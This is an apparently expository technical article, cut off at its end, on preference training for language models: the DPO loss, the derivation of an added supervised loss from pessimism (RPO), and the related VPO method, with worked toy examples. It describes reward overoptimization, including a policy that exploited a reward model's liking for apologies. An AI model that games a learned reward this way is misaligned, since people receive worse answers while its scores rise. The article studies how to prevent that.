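# Combining a preference loss with a supervised loss: how DPO plus SFT is derived and what it achieves

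## What goes wrong when a model is trained on a limited set of preferences?

Preference training adjusts a language model so that its answers agree better with human judgment. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and developers train the model on these picks by lowering a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on the data. Some methods add a second loss, which uses no comparisons and measures how far the model is from reproducing good answers. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) derived the sum of these two losses from a cautious treatment of uncertain preferences. They proved that, under certain conditions, it limits overoptimization, in which a model keeps gaining on a learned score while people like its answers less.

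### Imitating answers and comparing them

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers who treat the model as a decision-maker call it a policy and write π(a|x) for the probability it assigns to response a given prompt x.

The simplest way to shape a policy is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Someone supplies a good response a to a prompt x, and training raises the response's probability by lowering the SFT loss, −log π(a|x). The loss is 0.69 for a response with probability one half and 4.61 for a response with probability one in a hundred. OpenAI began training InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, with SFT on about 13,000 prompts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with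 human feedback*).

Training a model by imitation requires example responses, which are expensive to produce, and no single correct response would teach it politeness or the right tone. The usual argument for collecting preferences is that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset. A user asked who the South African president was, and one model answered "Jacob Zuma". The user preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The dataset records the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but not whether the user cared about the name, the caveat or the extra length.

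To learn from such pairs, one needs an assumption about how quality turns into choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Suppose every response has a reward r(x,a), a number for how good it is. Then the probability that a person prefers a to b is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If a has reward 1 and b has reward 0.5, people choose a about 62% of the time. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change their difference, so the percentage stays the same. Comparisons can therefore reveal only the differences between rewards, not their absolute level.

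Nobody observes the true rewards, so developers estimate them. A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single score. They fit it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice they minimize the average of

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

over the dataset. A pair that the model ranks correctly by a margin of 0.5 contributes 0.47 to this average, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same margin contributes 0.97.

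The labels are noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a separate test, Ouyang and colleagues divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. The second figure is respectable, since labelers predict one another's choices only slightly better. But the test measures how well reward models generalize to new labelers, and most problems with preference training come from new responses.

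### Chasing the reward on a leash

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy to produce responses that score well. They rarely let it chase the score freely. The usual objective is to maximize

average of r(x,a) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from which this stage starts, normally the product of SFT. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has drifted from it: take the responses that the new policy produces, compute the logarithm of π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) for each, and average. The weight β sets the price of drifting.

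Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. (Their own method, DPO, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model.)

How much the first reason matters depends on whether developers can collect new comparisons during training. In the offline setting, the pairs are fixed before training begins, so when the policy starts to write new kinds of answers, no labeler judges them. Ouyang and colleagues point out that developers can alternate between collecting comparisons and training, though most of the comparisons in their own study came from the supervised policies and some from later ones. Liu and colleagues assume the offline setting throughout.

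### The response that nobody compared

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a toy problem that has no prompts and three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy assigns probability 0.45 to a, 0.45 to b and 0.1 to c. The dataset holds one comparison, in which a was preferred to b.

A single comparison of a and b is too little to estimate even the gap between their rewards. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so a maximum-likelihood fit pushes it toward infinity. More comparisons of a and b would fix this. Suppose labelers supply enough for the fit to recover the difference of 0.5 exactly, and set the rewards of a and b to 1 and 0.5. The fitted reward of c can still be anything, because it does not appear in the loss. Values of −3, 0 and 3 fit the data equally well, and which value the fit produces depends on arbitrary details of how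 the reward model was built.

These accidents do not all do the same harm. Set β to 1 and maximize the objective exactly for each of the three values:

| Fitted reward of c | Probability of c after training | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.3% | 0.81 |
| 0 (correct) | 5% | 0.77 |
| 3 | 51% | 0.40 |

The reference policy has an average true reward of 0.68. Underestimating c's reward by 3 does no harm here, because c is a bad answer. Overestimating it by 3 makes the policy worse than it was before training, even though its average fitted reward rises from 0.98 to 1.92. Someone who tracked only the fitted reward would conclude that training had gone very well. This happens even with the KL penalty: with β at 0.1, the overestimate leads the policy to put almost all its probability on c. A larger β would limit the damage, but it would also limit what the policy can gain from the perfectly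 reliable comparison of a and b.

Overestimates generally do more harm than underestimates when we maximize an estimate in place of the true objective. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) proves a two-part bound on how much this can reduce performance. The first part is small if the estimate doesn't badly undervalue at least one reasonably good option. The second equals the largest overestimate of any option, so one large overestimate makes the whole bound large. Maximizing favors options with high estimates, and an estimate can be high because the option is good or because the error is large and positive. The chosen option therefore tends to be worse than estimated, which decision theorists call the optimizer's curse.

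Buckman and colleagues expect such cases to be common in realistic problems, where possible policies far outnumber the data and most of them are bad, so an option picked for its inflated estimate will probably be a poor one. Their experiments used a grid world and small arcade games, but the argument carries over fairly naturally to language, since the responses a model could write vastly outnumber those that anyone has compared.

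More data of the same kind may not help. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example with four responses. A policy that picks the response with the highest maximum-likelihood reward estimate falls short of the best response by at least 0.1 on average, for every number of comparisons above one. If the method instead lowers the estimated reward of responses that are poorly represented in the data, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

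### Overoptimization in trained models

Overoptimization is the loss of true quality that occurs when a policy is optimized too far against an imperfect learned reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They treated its scores as the true scores and used its preferences as training labels for smaller reward models. As they optimized policies against the smaller models, the true score rose at first and later fell.

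With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that point, more data led to higher true scores and less overoptimization. Adding a KL penalty acted much like stopping the training early, and it didn't measurably improve the true score at any given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

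More data helps only slowly in the theoretical model that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) present in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting policy. Labels in this model carry no information about responses outside the dataset, so a policy can at best choose well among the responses in the comparisons. The permitted divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data, since a looser limit risks overoptimization.

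They tested how peak true reward depends on M using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of the human. Over that five-hundredfold range, √log M grows by only about 40%. For their smallest reward model, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in that reward, while a curve proportional to M explained 57%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain, but there is little doubt that returns diminish steeply. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a new policy, so the experiments differ somewhat from ordinary practice.

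The decline happens because the responses themselves change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, defines the gap as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on the responses that produced its training data and how well it predicts them on the optimized policy's responses. This gap widens during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly, which the policy exploited. In ordinary answers, an apology may well go along with a considerate tone, but that connection disappears once a policy apologizes to raise its score.

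The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training the policy directly on preferences produced the same rise and fall.

### Coverage, pessimism and the puzzle of imitating twice

In offline learning, coverage is how well the data represent the responses that a given policy would produce. In the toy problem, the comparisons cover a policy that answers a or b but not one that answers c. A method that treats its fitted reward as accurate is safe only if the data cover every policy it might choose, which a few thousand comparisons can't be expected to do.

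Pessimism lowers the coverage requirement. A pessimistic method judges each policy by the least favourable reward that still fits the data reasonably well. If the fitted reward of c could lie anywhere from −3 to 3, a policy that always answers c is valued at −3, while one that always answers a is valued at 1 under every fit. The method therefore picks a, even if c is in truth the best of the three answers. Zhu and colleagues proved a guarantee for such a method that requires good coverage of only one target policy, the one whose performance one hopes to match.

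A crude way to be pessimistic is to stay close to the behaviour found in the data. Buckman and colleagues describe a family of algorithms that do this and liken them to imitation that allows small deviations. They also note that such an algorithm may not find the best policy even with unlimited data.

The method that Liu and colleagues propose brings imitation back into preference training. It minimizes the DPO loss, which compares responses, together with an SFT loss, which trains the model to imitate good responses, usually the chosen ones in the pairs. Ouyang and colleagues had already combined losses in preference training, adding a term that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text to reverse the drops in public benchmark scores that preference training had caused.

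Still, training the model to imitate again seems redundant at first. It has normally been through supervised fine-tuning before preference training starts, and the KL penalty already discourages it from moving away from the fine-tuned model.

Part of the answer is that the two rounds of imitation can have different targets. One of Liu and colleagues' reference models was trained on about 200,000 dialogues from the UltraChat dataset, whereas their SFT term imitates the chosen responses in UltraFeedback, a separate preference dataset. This difference alone does not explain why imitation should protect a policy from errors in a reward. Other researchers had already added SFT terms to their preference losses by 2024, but Liu and colleagues observe that no theory explained the benefit.

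## How can a policy stand in for a reward model?

Liu and colleagues start their explanation of the SFT term from a fact that DPO also relies on. For a given reference policy and KL weight β, every reward has exactly one best policy, and that policy determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt. A loss on rewards can therefore be rewritten as a loss on policies, with no need for a separate reward model.

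### From a reward to its best policy

Take a single prompt x and a reward r. The KL-regularized objective is to maximize

Σ_a π(a|x) · [r(x,a) − β log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x))],

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The policy that does this is

π_r(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · exp(r(x,a)/β) / Z_r(x), with Z_r(x) = Σ_a π_ref(a|x) · exp(r(x,a)/β).

The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. Dividing by the partition function, Z_r(x), makes the probabilities sum to one. When β is small, the factor grows quickly with reward, so the policy moves far from the reference toward high-reward responses.

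To prove the formula, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x,a) = β log(π_r(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + β log Z_r(x).

Now put the right-hand side in place of r in the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

β log Z_r(x) − β Σ_a π(a|x) log(π(a|x)/π_r(a|x)) = β log Z_r(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective therefore reaches its maximum only at π = π_r, where its value is β log Z_r(x). Rafailov and colleagues give essentially this proof but credit the formula to earlier work.

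The three responses from the toy problem show the arithmetic, here with β at 0.5:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Reward r | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| exp(r/β) | 7.39 | 2.72 | 1 |
| Reference probability × exp(r/β) | 3.33 | 1.22 | 0.10 |
| Optimal probability (divide by Z = 4.65) | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| β log(π_r/π_ref) | 0.23 | −0.27 | −0.77 |

The optimal policy scores 0.77 on the objective, compared with 0.68 for the reference policy. A policy that always answers *a* gets the highest reward, 1, but a KL penalty of 0.40 reduces its score to 0.60.

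### From a policy back to its reward

The last row of the table is computed from only the two policies and β. The entry for a is 0.5 higher than the entry for b, which matches the difference between their true rewards. Both entries are 0.77 below the true rewards, and this shortfall is β log Z.

Losing the overall level of the rewards for a prompt does no harm. Adding any amount f(x) to the rewards of all responses to a prompt x multiplies both the numerator of π_r and Z_r by exp(f(x)/β), so the policy stays the same. The Bradley-Terry probabilities also stay the same. Conversely, if two rewards have the same optimal policy, the inverted formula implies that they differ only in their β log Z terms, which depend on the prompt alone.

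So the equivalence is between policies and families of rewards, where a family contains all rewards that differ from one another only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each family has exactly one member of the form β log(π/π_ref), as long as the reference policy gives every response some probability. This is the member for which Z equals 1, which in the example is (0.23, −0.27, −0.77).

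However, a policy alone does not determine a reward, because the reward also depends on β. If β had been 0.1, the same probabilities would imply a reward gap of 0.1 between a and b. A finite reward cannot reduce a response's probability to zero, so a policy that gives a response zero probability corresponds to a reward of minus infinity for it.

### The DPO loss

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^94 possible responses of just twenty tokens, and Z sums over responses of every length. Fortunately, the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z_r(x) is the same in both. It cancels:

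P(a preferred to b) = σ(β log(π_r(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) − β log(π_r(b|x)/π_ref(b|x))).

This is the step that Rafailov and colleagues added. They treat the policy as the unknown and fit it to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood. The DPO loss is the average over the dataset of

−log σ(β log(π(chosen|x)/π_ref(chosen|x)) − β log(π(rejected|x)/π_ref(rejected|x))).

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with r replaced by the policy's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref). When training starts from the reference policy, the logarithm is zero for both responses, so every pair contributes 0.69 to the loss. Under the optimal policy in the table, a pair in which a beat b contributes 0.47, the same as under a reward model that scores a 0.5 higher than b.

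Each training pair requires the probabilities of both responses under the current policy and under the frozen reference. The policy does not have to generate any text during training. The same cancellation works when people rank several responses instead of comparing two. If the model that wrote the responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train a reference policy to imitate the chosen responses, so some DPO pipelines already included imitation of the preferred data in 2023.

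GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of forum posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time. The figure was 57% for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for maximizing a learned reward. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) later tuned PPO more carefully. It then beat DPO on every task they tried, from dialogue to competitive programming, so the two methods can evidently produce different models even though they share an objective on paper.

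### Two limits on the equivalence

The proof allowed π to be any distribution over responses, but a neural network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only some of them. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which DPO ends with a lower average true reward than the reference policy had, even with unlimited comparisons and exact minimization. Learning the reward accurately and then optimizing it would have raised the average. When no available policy can match all the reward gaps, DPO's result also depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data, because frequent pairs get more weight in the fit.

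Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, raise a different objection. From the formula for π_r,

log(π_r(a)/π_r(b)) = log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β.

Suppose the reference policy makes response b fifty times as likely as response a, but people prefer a, whose reward is 0.5 higher. With β at 0.5, the optimal policy still makes b about eighteen times as likely as a. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO is equivalent to reward-based training only when the optimal policy favours the chosen responses.

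They are right that a policy can lower its DPO loss while still favouring the rejected answer. But the derivation does not need their condition. It makes the reward gap between two responses proportional to the change in their log-probability gap from the reference policy, and this holds whichever response is likelier. Optimizing the true reward under the same KL penalty would give the same policy, including its preference for b. The example is therefore better evidence against trusting a poor reference policy than against the equivalence.

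### What DPO leaves open

A more serious difficulty remains even if the network can represent every policy and the reference is reasonable. Go back to the toy dataset with its single comparison, in which a beat b. The reference probabilities of a and b are equal, so they drop out of the DPO loss, and it becomes

log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β).

This is smallest, at zero, when π(b) = 0 and π(a) is any positive number. Response c does not appear in it. Xu and colleagues devised the example, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to the reference probabilities used here. With β at 0.5, some policies compare as follows:

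| Policy (a, b, c) | DPO loss | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Optimal for the true reward (0.72, 0.26, 0.02) | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.01, 0, 0.99) | 0 | 0.01 |

The last three policies have the same loss, but one is ideal and the other two are worse than the policy before training. The last policy almost never gives the answer that people chose.

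More comparisons of a and b would not determine the probability of c. If labelers pick a 62% of the time, as the true rewards predict, the loss is lowest when a is 2.72 times as likely as b. The policy (0.72, 0.26, 0.02) satisfies this, but so does (0.073, 0.027, 0.9), which gives c 90% of the time. *C2-DPO* (2025) notes that each pair has two probabilities to learn, but the loss supplies only one constraint. The solutions form a line, and at one end the probabilities of both responses fall to zero.

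*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that a policy can minimize the DPO loss if it agrees with the optimal policy on the responses in the data, even if the two differ on other responses.

This is another form of the problem in the toy example, where the data did not determine the reward of c. With β at 0.5, a reward model that places c about 0.75 above a would produce the policy (0.5, 0, 0.5). Xu and colleagues prove that every policy obtained by fitting a reward model and then optimizing it exactly also minimizes the DPO loss, so dropping the reward model does not remove its errors.

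They also prove that DPO has further solutions that the two-stage method cannot reach. Their proof uses a version of the example in which the reference policy never answers c. The KL penalty then rules out any policy that ever answers c, but a policy that answers c 90% of the time can still be a DPO solution. If the reference gives every response some probability, as language models normally do, these extra solutions disappear, and each DPO solution is the best policy, at least in the limit, for some reward that fits the comparisons equally well.

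In practice the two methods can still differ, because PPO trains on responses the policy generates and applies the KL penalty to them. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight responses. Both the reward model and DPO overvalued some responses missing from the comparisons, and DPO raised the probability of one from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept the probabilities of such responses low.

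### Why a larger β does not settle the matter

In the original objective, the KL weight β multiplies a divergence that covers every response the policy might give, including c. The DPO loss contains no such divergence. It uses β only to convert differences in log-probability into differences in reward for the two responses in a pair, so β does not rule out a policy like (0.5, 0, 0.5), which has moved a long way from the reference.

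With the 62% preference, for instance, β determines how strongly the policy should favour a over b. The ratio of their probabilities is 148 at β = 0.1 and only 1.1 at β = 5. At either setting, c can have any probability below 1. A policy that favours c remains consistent with the data at larger β, because raising β only makes the implied reward of c more extreme, and the data contain no comparison that contradicts it. For the policy (0.5, 0, 0.5), the implied reward of c exceeds that of a by β log 4.5, which is 0.75 at β = 0.5 and 7.5 at β = 5.

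A limit on the size of rewards would change this, but the ordinary DPO loss has none. If all implicit rewards had to lie between 0 and 1, then with β at 1 the probability of c could grow by at most a factor of 2.72 relative to that of a. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) imposes such a bound when analysing its own variant of DPO.

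The same thing happens in larger datasets. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) consider any number of pairs in which no response appears twice, and a policy that can adjust each response's probability separately. They show that the DPO loss reaches its minimum exactly when every rejected response has probability zero and every chosen response has a positive probability, however small. Nearly all the probability can therefore go to responses outside the dataset. They argue that β can slow the approach to such a policy but cannot prevent it, because a label that always favors the same response implies an infinite reward gap, which no finite penalty can offset.

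These assumptions are more realistic than they look, since most preference datasets have one label per pair and the models have billions of parameters. But in a real network, raising one response's probability also changes the probabilities of similar responses, so the result only describes which policies the loss permits. The network and the optimizer determine which of those policies training reaches.

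One remedy is identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the loss with a squared error. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues proposed it in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that the squared error penalizes the policy when the ratio of two responses' probabilities moves too far from its value under the reference policy. This prevents the infinite gap between a and b, but it does not determine the probability of c, because the IPO loss also depends only on the two responses in each pair.

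According to Barla and colleagues, the underlying fault is that DPO, like the two-stage method, treats the fitted reward as exact, however little data it is based on. An SFT term on the chosen response would break the tie between the policies in the example, since that term is lowest for (1, 0, 0).

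## How does caution about the reward turn into a supervised loss?

Many added terms, such as a direct penalty on answering c, would break the tie between DPO's solutions in the toy example. Liu and colleagues derived the SFT loss and a formula for its weight from a pessimistic objective for choosing a policy under an uncertain reward, rather than picking the loss because it works in that example.

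### The policy with the best worst case

The objective compares the trained policy π with a baseline policy π_base, which for now can be any fixed distribution over responses. Let L(r) be the preference loss of a reward r, the same average over the dataset that developers minimize when they fit a reward model. Liu and colleagues look for the policy that solves

max over π, min over r of { η · [average of r(x,a) − average of r(x,a⁰) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + L(r) },

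where the response a comes from π, the response a⁰ comes from π_base, and η is a positive weight.

For a fixed policy, the inner minimum over r finds the reward that gives the policy the smallest advantage over the baseline, while L(r) penalizes rewards that fit the data poorly. A policy that often answers c has a very bad worst case, because c was never compared, so its reward can be as low as the class of reward models allows. The outer maximum over π then picks the policy with the best worst case.

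The weight η sets the degree of caution. When it is small, only rewards that fit the comparisons almost perfectly can be the worst case, and as it grows, rewards that fit less well can be too.

Earlier pessimistic methods for preference data usually considered only reward functions whose loss was below a cut-off, and chose the worst of them. Liu and colleagues note that these methods include steps that are infeasible for a language model. Adding the loss to the objective removes the need for a cut-off.

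The objective needs a baseline because comparisons only provide information about differences between rewards. Without one, the search could lower the reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount, down to whatever limit the class imposes. This would leave the preference loss unchanged and lower every policy's score equally. Subtracting the baseline's average reward cancels such shifts. It also means that a policy identical to the baseline has an advantage of exactly zero under every reward. Moving away from the baseline is therefore worthwhile only if the new policy improves on it under all the rewards that fit the data reasonably well.

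Liu and colleagues include the KL term mainly for practical reasons, since it gives each reward a single best policy with a known formula. Without the term, the best policy for a given reward would always give the top-scoring response, and finding that response would mean searching all possible texts.

### Letting the reward go first

Nobody could train a language model on this objective as it stands. Each candidate policy has its own worst reward, so every update to the policy would require a new search. Liu and colleagues therefore swap the two operations and solve

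min over r, max over π of { the same expression }.

The order generally matters because the second choice can depend on the first, so the minimax value is at least as high as the maximin value. The two values are equal if the class of reward models meets certain conditions, which hold, for example, when the class contains the average of any two of its models.

The aim is to find a policy, so it is not enough for the maximin and minimax problems to have equal values. Without the KL term, several policies might be equally good for the minimax reward, and some of them might have a poor worst case. The KL term leaves only one best policy for each reward, and Liu and colleagues prove that the best policy for the minimax reward also solves the original maximin problem.

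The inner maximum is now easy. For a fixed reward, neither the baseline's average reward nor the preference loss depends on π. What remains is the ordinary KL-regularized objective, which has its maximum at π_r, where its value is β log Z_r(x). The problem becomes

min over r of { η · average of [β log Z_r(x) − r(x,a⁰)] + L(r) }.

The problem no longer requires a search over policies. Pessimism is now a penalty added to the loss that fits the reward to the comparisons. Among rewards that fit about equally well, the penalty favors those under which even the best policy gains little over the baseline.

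### How Z produces a log-probability

The penalty still looks impossible to compute, since Z sums over every possible response. DPO avoids this because β log Z appears in both rewards of a pair and cancels. In the penalty it appears only once in plain sight. But the reward of the baseline response contains it too, since

r(x,a⁰) = β log(π_r(a⁰|x)/π_ref(a⁰|x)) + β log Z_r(x).

Substituting this gives

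β log Z_r(x) − r(x,a⁰) = −β log π_r(a⁰|x) + β log π_ref(a⁰|x).

The last term depends only on the frozen reference policy, so it is a constant and can be dropped. The other term is β times the SFT loss on a response from the baseline.

Z disappears from both formulas. DPO subtracts one reward from another, which cancels Z and removes all information about responses outside the pair. The penalty subtracts β log Z, which depends on the rewards of all responses, from one response's reward. The result is β times the log of the ratio between that response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. The SFT loss therefore depends on the reward for c even though c never appears in the data, because a higher reward for c raises Z, which lowers the probability of the baseline response.

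The toy problem shows this in numbers. Set β to 0.5, keep the rewards of a and b at 1 and 0.5, and let the baseline always answer a:

| Reward of c | Best policy's value (β log Z) | Advantage over the baseline | Probability of a | β × SFT loss on a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.76 | −0.24 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.77 | −0.23 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 1.30 |

In every row, the SFT column exceeds the advantage by 0.40, the constant from the reference policy. (The advantage can be negative because the KL penalty applies only to the trained policy.) The preference loss is 0.47 in all three rows, so the comparison of a and b doesn't favor any row. The penalty rules out the harmful reward of 3 but barely distinguishes the two harmless ones.

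We can also see the result without the substitution. The proof of the formula for π_r shows that any policy π scores β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_r) on the KL-regularized objective. The best policy is π_r, and the baseline falls short of it by β · KL(π_base ‖ π_r). If this shortfall is small, the divergence is small, so π_r closely resembles the baseline. Optimizing a policy for a reward that gives π_r little advantage over the baseline therefore amounts to imitating the baseline.

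### The combined loss on three responses

Since each reward now enters only through its best policy, one can search over policies directly. Written for a policy, the preference loss L(r) is the DPO loss, and the whole objective is

DPO loss + ηβ · average of −log π(a⁰|x).

Liu and colleagues call the method Regularized Preference Optimization, or RPO. Training needs no reward model and no search for a worst case. RPO is the same as DPO when η is zero, and it approaches pure imitation of the baseline as η grows.

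The natural baseline in the toy problem is the distribution of chosen responses. There is only one comparison, so this baseline always answers a, and the combined loss is

log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β) − ηβ log π(a).

Neither part can be negative. The first is zero only if the policy never answers b, and the second is zero only if it always answers a, so the unique minimum is (1, 0, 0) for every positive η. The policy (0.5, 0, 0.5) has the same DPO loss as (1, 0, 0), but its combined loss is 0.69ηβ. For (0.01, 0, 0.99), the combined loss is 4.61ηβ.

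The maximin objective leads to the same policy, which always answers a. Lowering the rewards of b and c never raises the preference loss, so if rewards have no lower limit, any policy that sometimes answers b or c has a worst case of minus infinity. If the size of rewards were limited, the policy would give b and c a small probability.

Real labels are less consistent. Suppose a wins 62% of many comparisons with b, as expected from the true rewards. Minimizing the combined loss still gives c no probability. Between a and b, the DPO loss is lowest when a has a 73% share (with β at 0.5), while the SFT loss is lowest at 62%, a's share of the chosen responses. The combined loss is lowest in between, and close to 73% if η is small. So the SFT loss that protects against c also pulls the model mildly toward the frequencies in the data, which include the times when the worse answer won.

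A larger drawback is that c would get zero probability even if it were the best of the three answers. Little can be done about this with a fixed dataset, because nothing in the data distinguishes a good c from a bad one. If labelers were available, it would make more sense to generate c and ask them to judge it.

### The same loss from a biased reward fit

Around the same time, Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, derived a loss of the same form from a different starting point, and their derivation covers both situations. Their method, VPO, deliberately biases the maximum-likelihood fit of the reward. Control theorists had used such biased fits since 1982 to make systems explore.

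Let J*(r) be the value of the best policy under reward r, which is the average of β log Z_r(x) over prompts. Let ℓ(r) be the sum of the preference losses over all pairs, and let α be a positive weight. VPO fits the reward by minimizing

ℓ(r) + α · J*(r) in the offline setting, and

ℓ(r) − α · J*(r) in the online setting, where developers collect new comparisons during training.

The offline version prefers rewards that promise little, and the online version prefers rewards that promise a lot.

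J*(r) has the same problem with the level of rewards as the maximin objective. Cen and colleagues solve it by considering only rewards that average zero under a fixed calibration policy, π_cal. This has the same effect as subtracting the baseline's average reward, because that average is already zero when π_cal is the baseline. Li and Yan (2025) show this correspondence in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* by writing the subtraction explicitly in the VPO objective.

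Under the zero-average condition, the value of the best policy is

J*(r) = −β · average of log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

where the responses y come from π_cal. Dropping the constant again, the VPO loss for a policy is

sum of the DPO losses − αβ · average of log π(y|x) offline, and

sum of the DPO losses + αβ · average of log π(y|x) online.

The offline loss is RPO with π_cal as the baseline, apart from the use of a sum in place of an average.

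Without the calibration condition, there would be no SFT term. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that if nothing fixes the level of the rewards, adding the best policy's value to the fit has no effect on the resulting policies. The fit can raise or lower that value by any amount by shifting all the rewards for a prompt together, which leaves the best policy unchanged. They present this as a flaw in earlier exploration methods, including VPO, but their lemma leaves out VPO's calibration condition. The lemma therefore shows why the condition is needed and does not refute the method.

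Cen and colleagues also interpret the added term as a KL divergence. Up to a constant, it equals αβ · KL(π_cal ‖ π) offline, which pulls the policy toward the calibration policy π_cal, and the negative of this online, which pushes the policy away. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), runs in the opposite direction. It averages over responses that the trained policy generates, so DPO cannot simply compute it from a stored dataset. KL(π_cal ‖ π) instead averages over responses from π_cal, which developers can store in advance, and it becomes very large if the policy assigns very low probability to any of them.

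Developers can choose the calibration policy. If it is the reference policy, the offline loss resembles a common conservative approach in offline reinforcement learning. If it is the distribution of chosen responses, the loss is close to DPO-Positive, a variant Pal and colleagues had already proposed because DPO can make chosen responses less likely. Cen and colleagues describe Liu and colleagues' method as another choice of calibration policy.

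The VPO paper also connects the offline version to the older form of pessimism with a cut-off. The VPO policy maximizes its value under the worst reward whose loss is within some margin of the best fit. This margin depends on α and the policy, but it doesn't have to be calculated. The method therefore has the effect of accounting for uncertainty in the reward without measuring it, which is very hard to do for a large neural network.

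### What VPO achieves offline

The offline theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response, with unknown weights of limited size. Cen and colleagues set α to √N for N comparisons. Because the preference loss is a sum over N pairs, the imitation term has a weight of 1/√N relative to the average preference loss, so its influence fades as data accumulate. They prove that if the data have good enough coverage, then with high probability the gap between the learned policy's KL-regularized value and the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

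The bound depends on more than single-policy coverage. One factor measures how well the comparisons cover the optimal policy, as single-policy coverage requires. Another grows with the distance between the average features of the learned policy, which isn't known in advance, and those of the calibration policy. This distance gives more weight to directions with little data. If some feature never varies within the compared pairs, the paper's general limit on the squared distance can be as large as 4N, which makes the bound uninformative. The pull toward the calibration policy should keep the two policies close in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

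In small simulated problems with 10 or 50 possible responses, offline VPO came consistently closer to the optimum than a plain maximum-likelihood fit. Cen and colleagues then trained three language models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They made the preference pairs by matching each correct answer with each of three wrong ones. VPO scored higher than DPO and IPO on all three models. DPO's accuracy dropped sharply after about 1,000 training steps and kept falling, while VPO's held steady.

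Pessimism predicts this pattern, but supervised training on the correct answers alone might also have done well, since every chosen response is a correct answer. Cen and colleagues did not include that comparison.

### Reversing the sign

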